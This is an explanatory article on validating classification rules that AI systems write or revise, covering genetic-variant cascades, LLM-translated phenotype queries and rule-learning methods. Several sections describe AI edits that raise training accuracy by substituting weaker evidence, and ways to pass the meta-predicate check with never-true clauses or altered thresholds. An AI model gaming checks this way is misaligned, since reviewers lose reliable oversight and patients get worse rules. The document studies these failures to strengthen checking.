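# Checking classification rules written or revised by AI

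## Classification rules and what makes one valid

A classification rule states an explicit condition on a case and the class or action to assign when the case meets it. Examples are "if the household's monthly income is above the limit, refuse the benefit" and "if a genetic variant is common in the population, set it aside". Hospitals, laboratories, insurers and public agencies use such rules to sort more cases than their staff could assess individually. Experts used to write nearly all of these rules by hand, but AI systems now write and revise them too. A new, changed or deleted rule from such a system is a machine-proposed edit until someone accepts it. The edit can run without error, fit the data it came from and still be wrong. "Valid" has several meanings when applied to a rule, and what counts as wrong depends on which one is meant.

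Rules mostly work in groups. A rule set is all the rules that together decide a case, along with their order or weights. Some rule sets have no order. Others are lists. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) explains that, by convention, a list ends in a default rule, which has no condition and applies to any case that no earlier rule matched. A cascade is an ordered rule set in which the first rule whose condition holds decides the case.

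A rule in an ordered list applies only when every condition above it is false, as *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) points out, so the written condition is only part of the full condition. The fourth rule, for example, applies only when its own condition is true and the first three are false. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) repeats a long-standing complaint that readers have to reason through all the earlier rules to understand a single one.

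That is still far less work than reading a trained model such as a neural network, whose logic is encoded in a large number of numerical weights. *Smooth Sensitivity for Learning Differentially-Private yet Accurate Rule Lists* (2024) includes a short rule list that makes a yes-or-no prediction from a person's criminal record. It predicts yes if the person has any prior crimes, and otherwise the prediction depends on their juvenile record. Anyone can see which features the list uses, so a discriminatory feature would be obvious, whereas in a black-box model it may be difficult or even impossible to find. But readers still have to work out for themselves what a feature may be a proxy for. They can see that a lending rule uses postcode, for example, but the rule doesn't show them that postcode correlates with race.

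### A cascade for genetic variants

*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) gives a small cascade of this kind from work on AnFiSA, an open-source platform for sorting genetic variants. A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from the reference sequence. *Integrating 730,947 exome sequences with clinical literature improves gene discovery* (Guez, Goodrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the protein-coding parts of the genome alone, each person has an average of about 11,289 missense variants, which swap one building block of a protein for another. Each person also has about 204 variants that probably stop a gene copy from making a working protein, for instance by putting a stop signal in the middle of the gene. Geneticists call these loss-of-function variants.

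Most genetic variants a person carries are common in the population and of no interest to a doctor looking for the cause of a rare disease. The cascade sorts each variant into "include" (potentially disease-causing) or "exclude".

| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gnomAD allele frequency above 0.01 | Exclude |
| 2 | Loss-of-function variant, and the gene's pLI above 0.9 | Include |
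| 3 | Loss-of-function variant, and ClinVar status is "Pathogenic" | Include |
| 4 | REVEL score above 0.7 | Include |
| Default | None of the above | Exclude |

It is a teaching example. The working protocol in AnFiSA has 21 steps, and on one test genome it cuts 5,628,753 variants to 55.

gnomAD is a public database of DNA sequences, with *Exploring penetrance of clinically relevant variants in over 800,000 humans* putting its fourth version at 807,162 people. A variant's allele frequency is the share of gene copies in the database that carry it. The reasoning behind rule 1 is that a variant behind a severe, rare disease cannot turn up in one gene copy out of every hundred. The database is not a register of the healthy, however. The main professional guideline in the field, Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015), in *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, warns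 that population databases are known to contain pathogenic (disease-causing) variants.

pLI describes the gene and not the variant. Some genes show far fewer loss-of-function variants in the population than chance would produce, presumably because people who lose a copy tend to fall ill or have fewer children. Such a gene is "constrained", and a pLI close to 1 marks it. Cut-offs for measures like this belong to a particular version of the data. For LOEUF, a newer measure of the same thing, the recommended line moved from 0.35 to 0.6 when gnomAD reached version 4, as *Inherited burden for disease predisposition in diverse populations* records. A rule copied from an older script would keep its wording and pick out different genes.

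ClinVar is a US government archive in which laboratories and researchers deposit their own classifications of variants. ClinVar's staff do not curate these classifications. REVEL is a score for missense variants that, according to *Updated ACMG/AMP specifications for variant interpretation and gene curations*, combines the output of 13 other prediction tools. A higher score means the variant is more likely to do damage. Anyone can read rule 4, but the score it tests comes from models that almost nobody can interpret.

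An invented variant puts a stop signal early in a gene. One gene copy in 50,000 carries it (a frequency of 0.00002), the gene's pLI is 0.4, and ClinVar lists the variant as "Pathogenic". It has no REVEL score because it is not a missense variant. Rule 1 does not apply because the frequency is well below 0.01. Rule 2 is only half met, because the variant is loss-of-function but the pLI is below 0.9. Rule 3 is fully met, so the outcome is "include" and Rule 4 is not reached.

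Suppose a second laboratory submits the same variant to ClinVar as "likely pathogenic". If anything, this strengthens the case for including the variant. But ClinVar joins compatible classifications with a slash, so the combined label becomes "Pathogenic/Likely pathogenic", while the code for rule 3 tests for the exact word "Pathogenic". If the combined label reaches the rule unaltered, the variant falls through to the default and the cascade excludes it.

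Rule 4 also has a mismatch between its code comment, which describes damaging missense variants, and its condition, which tests only the REVEL score. Bouzinier and colleagues derive the cascade from a nested decision tree in which a loss-of-function variant never reaches the REVEL test. But cells can read one gene in several versions, called transcripts, and a single DNA change may disable one transcript while changing a single building block of the protein made from another. Such a variant can count as loss-of-function and also have a high REVEL score. If the gene has a low pLI and the variant has no ClinVar entry, the tree excludes the variant but the cascade includes it. There are probably few variants like this, but because of them the tree and the cascade are not quite equivalent, although the paper presents them as the same logic.

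### Five things "valid" can mean

In the least demanding sense, a rule is valid if it is well-formed, meaning that a computer can parse it and every name in it refers to something. If "gnomAD_AF" in rule 1 is misspelled as "gnomAD_FA", the rule cannot run, even though the idea behind it is still sound. Misspelled values are worse than misspelled names because the rule still runs. AnFiSA's text editor accepts any text as a value, so if someone enters "stop_gain" instead of the official term "stop_gained", that part of the rule never matches anything.

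A rule can also run without errors but conflict with other rules. Suppose an AI system notices that a few common variants do cause disease, and proposes a new rule directly below rule 1 that includes any variant with a frequency above 0.05 that ClinVar lists as "Pathogenic". The rule is medically reasonable and uses suitable evidence. But every variant above 0.05 is also above 0.01, so rule 1 has already excluded it, and the new rule can never decide a case. Accuracy figures won't reveal the problem, because the results are identical with and without the rule. The new rule fails on logical consistency, which can only be judged by looking at a rule's place among the others.

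A rule is accurate on data if its answers agree with the labels on cases whose class is already settled. One expert-backed rule that falls short grades REVEL scores in the cancer-risk gene MSH2 by cut-offs derived from all disease genes pooled together, although predictors behave differently from gene to gene. When Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026), in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, applied the pooled cut-offs to MSH2 variants of known status, only 53% received evidence in the right direction. Cut-offs fitted to MSH2 alone reached 93%, though that figure may be somewhat too high if the same variants were used in the fitting. Rule 4 could have the same fault because it uses a single cut-off of 0.7 for every gene, and only about 3% of disease-associated genes have enough settled variants to fit their own cut-offs.

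Measured accuracy is also only as reliable as the labels used to measure it. Richards and colleagues caution that disease databases often contain wrongly classified variants. If a test set's labels came from ClinVar, rule 3 would look close to perfect because it takes its answer from ClinVar.

A rule may agree with every label and still use the wrong kind of evidence. If a hospital sequences its sickest patients on a newer machine, the pathogenic variants in its records will tend to have higher values of QD, a measure of sequencing quality. A rule that classifies rare variants with a high QD as pathogenic would then fit the hospital's data, including cases nobody used to write the rule. But it would be worthless, because QD reflects the machine and gives no information about the disease.

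Bouzinier and colleagues in effect give each variable an evidence type, a label for what the variable is evidence of, at what scale, and how it was obtained. For example, QD measures technical quality at the scale of the variant, and pLI is population-genetic evidence at the scale of the gene, obtained by computation. They use meta-predicates to specify, in machine-checkable form, which types a rule must use. Beyond fitting the data, an epistemically valid rule has evidence that is of a kind that can support its conclusion and that comes from a real source. A rule with a sensible threshold fails the second requirement if it cites a guideline that does not exist.

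A classification rule can have a perfect positive predictive value and still miss people it is meant to find. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies that infer from health records whether a patient is transgender, nearly all of them with hand-written rules. One study, at a healthcare system in Utah, relied on diagnosis codes and had a positive predictive value of 1, meaning that reviewers confirmed every flagged patient whose chart they checked. But the Utah researchers noted that some patients never tell their clinicians they are transgender, or ask them to leave the code off because of insurance. The rule finds only patients with a recorded diagnosis code, and its positive predictive value doesn't account for the patients it misses. Eleven of the 20 studies measured only positive predictive value.

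The last sense is correctness in the judgement of the field. Clinical geneticists would object to rule 1, even though it parses, nothing contradicts it, it is right about the great majority of common variants, and population frequency is proper evidence that a variant is harmless. Rule 1 draws the line at 1%, but their 2015 guideline let frequency alone settle a variant as benign only above 5%. In *Updated Recommendation for the Benign Stand Alone ACMG/AMP Criterion*, Ghosh, Harrison and colleagues (2018) found 103 variants above 5% that had been reported as pathogenic. After review, they exempted nine from the 5% threshold and classed four of those as pathogenic. One of the four is Cys282Tyr in the gene HFE, a cause of hereditary hemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron. Rule 1 excludes this variant. Nothing in the rule restricts it to rare diseases, though a defender could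 fairly answer that the cascade is meant for them and that hemochromatosis is not very rare.

Rule 4 is lenient, which is defensible for drawing up a shortlist but would not be for making a diagnosis. The 2015 guideline allowed computer predictions to count only as "supporting" evidence, the weakest grade. *REVEL Is Better at Predicting Pathogenicity of Loss-of-Function than Gain-of-Function Variants* describes later advice that lets high scores from some tools count for more. In the points system that *Functional characterization of SDHB variants clarifies hereditary pheochromocytoma and paraganglioma risk* uses, strong evidence is worth 4 points and "likely pathogenic" takes at least 6, so a variant whose only evidence is a strong REVEL score stays at "uncertain significance".

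Accepted practice also changes. Professional bodies are rewriting the standard, and the *SVCv4 Pilot Calculator* from ClinGen, the consortium that refines the criteria, labels the new version a draft and not for clinical use. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues report a trial of that draft on 30 variants in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*. One missense variant reached 8 points, "likely pathogenic", on predictive data alone, and all 25 classifications agreed. If the final standard still allows this, rule 4 will be closer to accepted practice even though nobody has edited the rule. Rule 1 may end up further from it, because *Specification of frequency criteria for secondary findings genes* sets frequency cut-offs separately for each gene and disease.

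### Why a wrong rule repeats its error

A rule gives the same answer wherever its condition holds, so a fault in the condition affects a whole group of similar cases. A caseworker who misjudges one file, by contrast, may well judge the next one correctly. A benefits rule that treats a one-off back payment as regular income would refuse everybody who received a back payment that month. A credit rule that scores a missing payment history as a bad one would turn down recent immigrants and young people as groups. If such applicants are 2% of the total, the rule can misjudge all of them and still be 98% accurate.

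Gronsbell and colleagues describe a rule from a Boston hospital system that flagged patients as transgender when their recorded legal sex, sex assigned at birth and gender identity did not match. Chart review showed that every patient flagged by this rule alone was cisgender.

In genetics, a rule's result for a variant repeats for everyone who carries it. *Carrier Frequencies of Medically Actionable Pathogenic Variants in the Russian Population* reports the HFE variant at a frequency of 7.1% among non-Finnish Europeans and 2.8% in a Russian cohort, where 2,339 people had one copy and 38 had two. Rule 1 would discard the variant in all 2,377. This probably matters little for people with one copy, because the disease normally takes two. For the other 38, it would remove the only HFE finding that the study counts as reportable.

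## How AI systems write and revise rules, and where errors enter

An AI system can write a classification rule by translating a human-written document, finding a pattern in labelled cases, or changing an existing rule that gets cases wrong. It can also write a rule from memory, without a document or data. The likely mistakes depend on which of these routes it takes. The system is usually a large language model, a program that has been trained on a vast amount of text and can write both prose and computer code. In most of the methods below, the model only writes the rule, and ordinary software then applies it to each case.

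### Translating a written definition

Medical researchers publish phenotype definitions, which are sets of rules for identifying patients with a particular condition from health records. The rules combine diagnosis codes, drugs, test results and dates, and are mostly presented as prose, tables and flowcharts. Every hospital that wants to use a definition has to turn it into a query for its own database. Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, tested whether language models could do this.

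The study used five definitions from PheKB, a public repository: acute kidney injury, autoimmune disease, familial hypercholesterolemia (inherited high cholesterol), major cardiovascular events and type 2 diabetes. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 each received every definition in three forms (the whole document, the text and tables alone, and the diagrams alone), for a total of 30 queries. For each query, the model extracted the logic, checked it against the document, wrote the query and reviewed its own code. Two experts scored the queries from 0 to 4 on seven scales, such as logic, timing and choice of medical codes. Their scores agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.80 for o3's queries and 0.90 for Claude's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

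All 30 queries ran after minor fixes. Scores hardly changed when the models had only the text and tables but fell sharply when they had only the diagrams. The experts sorted the errors into seven categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logic misrepresented | o3 accepted a single diagnosis or test result as proof of autoimmune disease, where the definition requires repeated diagnoses over time |
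| Medical codes missing | Claude, working from the kidney-injury diagram, left out so many codes that the query was unusable |
| Database errors | o3 used placeholder table names in the autoimmune query |
| Wrong thresholds | Claude set a stage of kidney injury at 3.0 times the patient's normal creatinine (a waste product in the blood) or more, where the definition requires strictly more than 3 times |
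| Hallucinations | Claude added autoimmune diseases that are not in the definition and omitted many that are |
| Over-generalisation | o3 merged several separate routes to a diabetes diagnosis into one broad "or", and dropped the visit counts and time limits |
| Format misread | Both models, working from the cholesterol diagram, left out patients' grounds for exclusion, such as very high triglycerides |

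Yan and colleagues illustrate the categories with examples but don't count the errors, so the study doesn't show which error is most common. It does show that a model's check of its own work is a weak safeguard. Both models had instructions to confirm that every detail came from the document, but the invented diseases remained. Autoimmune disease was also the definition with the highest scores, which the researchers attribute to the clear pseudo-code (structured, code-like instructions) in its document. Both models date from 2025, and current ones probably make fewer of these errors.

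### Writing rules from memory

Sometimes there is no document to translate into rules. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, clinicians in Melbourne had to write triage rules for patients who reported their own symptoms and vital signs several times a day. Their 41 rules sort each report into red (high risk), green (low risk), amber (the default) or uncertain (for missing or incomplete data). In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write rules for the same job, then ran the generated rules on the records of 109 patients, which contained 3,277 triage decisions. The study's "accuracy" is the share of decisions on which a generated rule set matched the clinicians' rules. It doesn't directly measure how the patients fared, and a generated rule that improved on the clinicians' version would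 count as wrong.

In the first part of the study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to choose the variables themselves. Most prompts produced rules about things like masks, curfews and intensive-care occupancy, which don't help triage a patient at home. The best prompt included a worked example from finance and named the green, amber and red levels. Even then, only 6 of 20 rule sets used variables that the clinicians' system recorded, and those matched its decisions between 1.7% and 26.4% of the time.

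Naming the variables in the prompt greatly improved agreement with the clinicians, to an average of between 32% and 82% depending on the model and the style of prompt. Grok-4 did best, when the researchers had it write a clinical protocol, then monitoring rules, then the code. But results varied widely between attempts. Given that same sequence of prompts ten times, GPT-3.5 produced rule sets whose agreement with the clinicians ranged from 15% to 86% of decisions, even though the researchers had set its randomness to the minimum. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the spread is still a reason not to judge a method by one good rule set.

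### Finding rules in labelled cases

A model can look for rules in labelled cases, if there are any. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for short texts, in tasks such as spotting fake reviews and predicting which of two tweets more people will share. The model gets 20 labelled examples and proposes up to five rules in plain English. A language model then applies each rule to every training text and answers yes, no or "does not apply". Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, uses these answers to give each rule a weight.

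Next, the model receives the 20 training texts on which the weighted rules did worst, and it revises the rules or adds new ones. The cycle repeats until results on a separate set of texts stop improving, and the final set has at most ten rules. These rules identified fake reviews with 70.9% accuracy, against 53.9% when the same model judged the reviews without rules. For tweets, accuracy rose only from 63.5% to 65.7%.

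These rules are easy to read, but they are less explicit than a test of blood pressure. One rule is that people share tweets with a "personal voice" more often if the tweets "convey authenticity", and a person or model has to judge whether each tweet does. The rule appeared after a round in which the hard cases included two tweets promoting a video called "Meet my dad", and it received the largest weight in the set. It may reflect a real pattern in tweets, or it may owe a good deal to the particular tweets the model was given.

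### Medical Heuristic Learning, step by step

*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines memory, labelled cases and repeated revision in one method. Like Trace2Policy and RuleChef, it uses labelled cases to improve rules. The researchers first split the patients into training, validation and test sets.

Ordinary software called a statistical probe summarises each variable in the training set. It records the variable's average and spread, how often its value is missing, and how strongly the variable alone is associated with the outcome. The probe leaves out combinations of variables because estimates for them are unstable in small samples.

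The medical-knowledge probe gives a language model a description of the task and the names of the variables, but no patient data. The model fills in a table that lists, for each variable, the expected link with the outcome, a clinical reason, a suggested threshold, and a confidence level of high, medium or low.

The model uses the two summaries to write version 0, a short Python program. The program can be a series of if-then branches or a points system. A points system might give two points for an age of 65 or more and three for low blood pressure, and answer "yes" for a total of four or more. Every branch must have a comment giving its medical reason or its purpose.

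In each round of revision, the model receives a sample of the training patients that the current version misclassifies, and a sample of those that it misclassifies but the previous version got right. It also receives every earlier version with the reasons given for it. It may adjust one or two thresholds or weights, or add or remove up to two rules. Software checks that the new program has the right name and format, contains no undefined names, and loads. A version that passes these checks goes into the record even if it is less accurate than the one before.

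At the end, software compares all the versions on the validation patients. It picks the one that does best on the measure the researchers ranked first, and uses the next measure only to break a tie. Data from the test patients is used once, after the version has been chosen.

In their worked example, Xu and colleagues describe the revisions as responses to "validation feedback", but according to their methods section and published prompt, the model receives only training errors. If errors on validation patients had guided the edits, those patients would no longer be held-out cases, meaning labelled cases that nobody used to write or revise the rules. Even under the published method, results on validation patients help determine which version of the rules is chosen, so only the test patients give an unbiased estimate of the rules' performance.

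#### From version 0 to version 9

The worked example uses 3,000 training patients from a private intensive-care database. Version 0 of the rule had a sensitivity of about 0.95, so it flagged 95% of the patients who had the outcome. But its specificity was about 0.15, so it correctly cleared only 15% of those who did not. In a group of 1,000 patients, half of them with the outcome, it would flag about 900, including 425 false alarms, and miss about 25 who had the outcome.

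The first few revisions mainly raised specificity, and later ones adjusted the balance slightly. The software chose version 9. Over three runs with this amount of data, the chosen versions averaged a sensitivity of 0.785 and a specificity of 0.625. In the same group of 1,000, those averages would mean roughly 190 false alarms and 110 missed patients.

The revisions removed more than half of the false alarms but increased the number of missed patients about fourfold. Accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.705, but whether the later rules are better for an intensive-care unit depends on how much worse a missed patient is than a false alarm. The researchers make that judgment, perhaps without noticing, when they rank the measures.

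F1, a popular measure, is a poor way to choose the top-ranked rules here. It combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. If half the patients have the outcome, a rule that flags everybody scores 0.667. Xu and colleagues also compared seven model configurations on predicting depression from blood measurements in UK Biobank, a large British health study. GPT-5.5's rules had a specificity of only 0.192 but the highest F1, at 0.664, which is no better than flagging everyone would score.

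### What the model's medical knowledge is worth

The "medical knowledge" in this method comes from the language model's memory. The prompt requires a reason, a threshold and a confidence level for each variable, but not a source. A suggested threshold could come from a guideline or an outdated textbook, or the model could have made it up, and the table wouldn't show which. The confidence level doesn't help much because it is the model's own estimate.

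The memory can still be useful as a starting guess. Xu and colleagues ran the method with and without the knowledge probe, keeping the statistical probe in both cases.

| Training patients | Intensive care, without | Intensive care, with | Depression, without | Depression, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.571 | 0.641 | 0.526 | 0.533 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.561 | 0.548 |
| 1,000 | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.573 | 0.583 |
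| 3,000 | 0.712 | 0.705 | 0.585 | 0.561 |

The figures are average accuracies over three runs, and random guessing would score 0.5. In intensive care, the model's memory helped when there were few patients to learn from but added nothing once there were 1,000. For depression, it made little difference at any sample size, perhaps because medicine has few established thresholds linking blood molecules to depression.

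The memory is still not good evidence for a particular threshold. Xu and colleagues argue that implausible thresholds tend to show up as clusters of training errors or one-sided predictions. That is likely if a threshold affects many patients, but much less likely if it affects only a handful, or if it has no medical basis but happens to fit the data. If the model moves a threshold to correct a few misclassified patients, it may still give a plausible medical reason in the comments, and a reader can't tell whether that reason or the patients prompted the change. The researchers accept that readable rules do not guarantee causal validity or clinical safety.

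*MoRE-LLM* (Koebler, Thon and Buettner, 2025) gives an example of GPT-4 replacing thresholds derived from data with numbers from memory. An algorithm had derived a rule from a neural network trained on patient records: predict diabetes if plasma glucose is above 126, age above 41 and body mass index above 35.3. GPT-4 raised the age to 45, on the grounds that risk grows especially after that age, and lowered the body mass index to 30, because people above 30 generally count as obese. But 30 is the medical threshold for obesity, not diabetes. Raising the age also makes the rule apply to fewer people, while lowering the body mass index makes it apply to more.

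To avoid relying on the model being right, Koebler and colleagues train a separate component on the data to decide, for each case, how much weight to give the rule and how much to give the neural network. The results were still mixed. In one setup for diabetes, the model's revisions cut the number of rules from 21 to 8, and accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.78. In another, for credit risk, they cut it from 21 to 13, and accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.69.

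### Sorting the errors by stage

The seven categories for phenotype queries describe what a faulty query looks like. Someone checking a rule also needs to know at what stage the error entered, because that determines what to compare the rule with.

If the model misread a document it was given, a reviewer can still compare the rule with that document. The autoimmune query that accepted a single diagnosis is a clear case of misreading. The kidney-injury threshold is less clear. The model wrote "3.0 or more" instead of "more than 3", and it could have misread the document or remembered another definition of the same disease. The error affects only patients at exactly three times their normal level, so a handful of test cases would probably miss it.

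When there is no source, reviewers have nothing to check the content against. This is true of the triage rules that models wrote from memory and of the knowledge table in Medical Heuristic Learning. A model may also cite a source that does not exist, as happened in a pipeline for writing physiological rules, which makes the missing source harder to notice.

A model can invent a threshold even when it has a good document. Claude Opus 4.1 added a creatinine cut-off of 30 that isn't in the definition to one kidney-injury query. Invented numbers look as exact as real ones. The body mass index of 30 in the diabetes rule is a borderline case, because the model took a real threshold from a different question.

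Overfitting happens when a rule captures an accident of the sample. Methods that revise rules from their errors are especially prone to it, because they keep showing the model the cases that fit worst. Some of those cases are real exceptions, but others are mislabelled, and the two look the same. If the model writes a rule to explain a mislabelled case, the rule reproduces the labelling error. Limiting the size of each edit, as Xu and colleagues do, slows overfitting but doesn't stop it over many rounds. Yang and colleagues warn that their method can pick up spurious correlations.

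Lost exceptions are easy to overlook because losing them barely lowers accuracy. RLIE discards any proposed rule that applies to fewer than 20% of the training texts, which keeps the rule set short and general but also excludes rules for rare cases. In the triage study, the clinicians had 41 rules, while seven of the eight models had a median of between 4 and 9 rules per set. Sivasothy and colleagues point out that clinicians tend to write rules for rare but critical situations, whereas models favour common patterns.

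The researchers found two errors in how the generated rules used the "uncertain" level. The rules failed to assign it to incomplete data, and models had also made it the default in place of amber. The prompts may be partly responsible, since the researchers suggest that future prompts should state the default and define "uncertain". The first error is serious for a patient at home who stops reporting an oxygen level, because the clinicians' rules mark the report as uncertain, while a generated rule set may classify the same patient as green.

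## Checking that a rule uses the right kind of evidence

A rule that calls rare variants pathogenic because a newer machine sequenced them can fit every case a hospital has. To reject it, a checker needs a statement of what each variable is evidence of, which the data doesn't contain. *AnFiSA* (Bouzinier, Etin and colleagues), an early description of the platform, sorted its variables by scale, field of knowledge and method. In April 2026 Bouzinier and colleagues turned this scheme into a type system with a formal test. They say it prevents an AI system from introducing invalid logic while trying to improve the statistics. This is true of only some edits, which the formula identifies.

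### Four labels for each variable

Every variable in AnFiSA has a label on up to four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it records | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the variable is for | Evidence, provenance (technical quality), phenotype (the patient's traits) |
| Knowledge domain | The field it comes from | For evidence: human, animal, population or functional genetics, or epigenetics. For provenance: call annotations. For phenotype: phenotypic data or inheritance mode |
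| Scale | What it describes | Variant, variant in transcript, transcript, position, gene, window (a stretch of DNA) |
| Method | How someone obtained it | Clinical evidence, statistical genetics, bioinformatics inference, experiments in living organisms, in cell culture or of other kinds |

The labels are in a dictionary of more than 100 variables, a text file that geneticists can edit without changing the program. Each knowledge domain belongs to one purpose, so the four dimensions aren't quite independent, although the paper calls them that. For example, a variable under "call annotations" always has the purpose "provenance", so a requirement on purpose adds nothing once the domain is fixed.

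Meta-predicates are short lines above a rule's condition, each naming a dimension and the label required for that dimension. For the rule that excludes common variants, they require evidence from population genetics at the scale of the variant. Older languages for clinical rules have nothing similar. For example, HL7's Clinical Quality Language can check that a value is a number or a date, but not that it is the right kind of evidence. However, it supports reasoning about time, which AnFiSA does not.

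### The test

Let M be the set of meta-predicates attached to a rule, and V the set of variables in its condition. Each meta-predicate m names a dimension, dim(m), and a required label, val(m). The rule is valid if:

∀ m ∈ M  ∃ v ∈ V : label(v, dim(m)) = val(m)

For every requirement, the rule must contain at least one variable that meets it. The software runs this test when it loads the rules, before it sorts any variants, and lists the requirements that no variable meets. For example, a rule might exclude variants in genes with a pLI below 0.9, while its meta-predicates require human-genetics evidence about the variant. The rule meets neither requirement, because pLI is population-genetic evidence about the gene.

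A rule can be valid even if no single variable meets all of its requirements. One valid rule in the paper excludes a variant if its sequencing quality is low or if its gene is not mainly active in the brain. The rule's meta-predicates require provenance, which the quality score supplies, and epigenetics, which the gene-activity variable supplies.

This becomes a problem when the requirements are meant to describe a single piece of evidence. For example, a rule might be required to use clinical evidence from human genetics about the variant. The condition "the gene is known to cause disease and the variant is rare" would pass if the dictionary labels the first half as clinical evidence about a gene and the second half as population data about a variant. But most rare variants in disease genes are harmless. In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*,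 Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) estimated that only 4.41% of the rare missense variants in their gnomAD sample were pathogenic, even though every gene in that sample had at least one known pathogenic variant.

### An edit that fails

Bouzinier and colleagues illustrate the test with an imagined AI edit. The original rule includes any variant tagged "DM" (disease-causing mutation) in HGMD, a database of published variants linked to inherited disease. The AI system finds that accuracy on its training set rises if the rule instead includes any variant rated possibly or probably damaging by PolyPhen, a prediction program. It makes the change and leaves the meta-predicates unchanged.

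| Requirement | HGMD tag | PolyPhen prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Domain: human genetics | Meets it | Population genetics |
| Scale: variant | Meets it | Variant in transcript |
| Method: clinical evidence | Meets it | Bioinformatics inference |

The new rule fails all three requirements, so the software rejects it however much accuracy it gained.

It would have been a bad rule. Pejaver and colleagues found that PolyPhen-2, at its developers' default cut-off of 0.902, flagged 29.3% of the 363,894 rare missense variants in their gnomAD sample. If 4.41% of those variants are pathogenic, then at least 85% of the flagged variants are not, even if PolyPhen-2 flags every pathogenic one. A score at the cut-off is about twice as common among pathogenic variants as among benign ones, which raises a variant's chance of being pathogenic from 4.4% to about 8%. The edit would probably flag more variants,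 since it also accepts "possibly damaging".

The rise in accuracy may not have been real either. Prediction programs do better on variants that their developers used for training, so Pejaver and colleagues removed such variants from their data. An AI system that tests PolyPhen on well-known variants may be using variants from PolyPhen's training data, which would make the program look more accurate than it is.

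The paper's other imagined edit is harder for a human reviewer to spot. A rule includes loss-of-function variants by checking Transcript_consequence, which gives a variant's effect on a particular transcript. The AI system replaces this variable with Canonical_Annotation, which describes the variant as a whole. The list of accepted values stays the same, and the comment above the rule still sounds right. But the rule requires the scale "variant in transcript", and the new variable has the scale "variant", so the test rejects the edit.

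### Edits that pass

Now suppose the AI system keeps the HGMD check but extends the rule to include a variant if HGMD tags it "DM" *or* PolyPhen predicts damage. V now contains both variables. The edit passes because the HGMD tag still meets the requirements on domain, scale and method. But the new rule includes every variant that the rejected rule would have, even the false alarms.

Adding a variable to V can't turn a met requirement into an unmet one, so an AI system can add any variables to a valid condition without making it invalid. While the meta-predicates and the dictionary stay the same, an edit to a valid condition fails only if it removes the last variable that met some requirement.

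The result also depends only on which variables appear in the condition, not on how the condition uses them. If an AI system lowers the cut-off in the allele-frequency rule from 0.01 to 0.00001, V is unchanged and the rule passes. The cascade would then exclude the invented stop-signal variant that one gene copy in 50,000 carries, although ClinVar lists it as pathogenic. Bouzinier and colleagues acknowledge that a rule with a wrong threshold can satisfy every meta-predicate. This is a large gap, because adjusting thresholds is one of the main changes that methods such as Medical Heuristic Learning let a model make.

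A rule passes even with its action reversed. For example, the allele-frequency rule still passes with "include" in place of "exclude", although it then selects every common variant that reaches it.

The paper presents meta-predicates as an extension of design by contract, a practice in which programmers write down what must be true before a piece of code runs and what the code guarantees afterwards, so that software can check both. It cites an article on the 1996 loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused code from Ariane 4 that relied on a limit recorded in an obscure part of a document but not in the code itself. An AI system that edits someone else's rule may likewise not know what the author assumed. Contracts normally cover the result as well, but meta-predicates do not cover a rule's action.

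Bouzinier and colleagues also suggest that meta-predicates narrow the search when an AI system generates rules, because it has to consider only rules that satisfy the constraints. Under the current test, meta-predicates don't narrow what the rules can do. Any condition C can be extended to "C, or HGMD both tags the variant DM and does not tag it DM". The added part is never true, so the rule behaves exactly as before, but the HGMD tag is now in V and meets the requirements. A reviewer would notice such an obvious contradiction. An added part that is true for one variant in a million would also meet the requirements while barely changing the rule's behavior, and it would be much harder to notice.

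### A stricter test

The test is deliberately lenient. The paper argues that some rules mix types of evidence for good reason, and that a test that rejected every mixed rule would raise too many false alarms and discourage adoption. It expects the test to be tightened if the field gets used to keeping differently typed variables in separate rules. The paper promises a discussion of alternatives, but its section on limitations doesn't contain one.

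It is reasonable to worry that a strict test for the right kind of evidence might reject sensible rules. Rule 2 of the teaching cascade needs both functional evidence about the variant and population evidence about the gene. The working protocol has a sensible rule that excludes variants listed as benign in ClinVar, but only if the entry has at least two stars. The stars reflect how thoroughly someone has reviewed the entry, so they are arguably provenance and not clinical evidence, and a strict test might reject the rule for using them.

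In a strict test, every variable would have to match. Taken literally, this would reject any rule whose meta-predicates name two scales, because a variable can have only one. A workable version treats the labels in the meta-predicates as a list of what is permitted:

∀ v ∈ V  ∀ d ∈ D : label(v, d) ∈ P(d)

D is the set of dimensions in the meta-predicates, and P(d) is the set of labels they list for dimension d. "Or PolyPhen predicts damage" fails this test because bioinformatics inference is not a permitted method. The paper's abstract says that meta-predicates assert which evidence types are "permissible", which fairly describes the strict test, but the software only tests whether certain types are present.

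The strict test also has a weakness. If a rule permits both clinical and computational evidence, an edit that drops the clinical variable can still pass. The lenient test would catch this, so the two work best together.

| Edit, with existing meta-predicates unchanged | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the HGMD tag with PolyPhen | Fails | Fails |
| Add "or PolyPhen predicts damage" | Passes | Fails |
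| Drop the clinical variable from a rule that requires clinical and computational evidence | Fails | Passes |
| Change the allele-frequency cut-off | Passes | Passes |
| Reverse the action of the allele-frequency rule | Passes | Passes |
| Add a separate PolyPhen rule with accurate meta-predicates | Passes | Passes |

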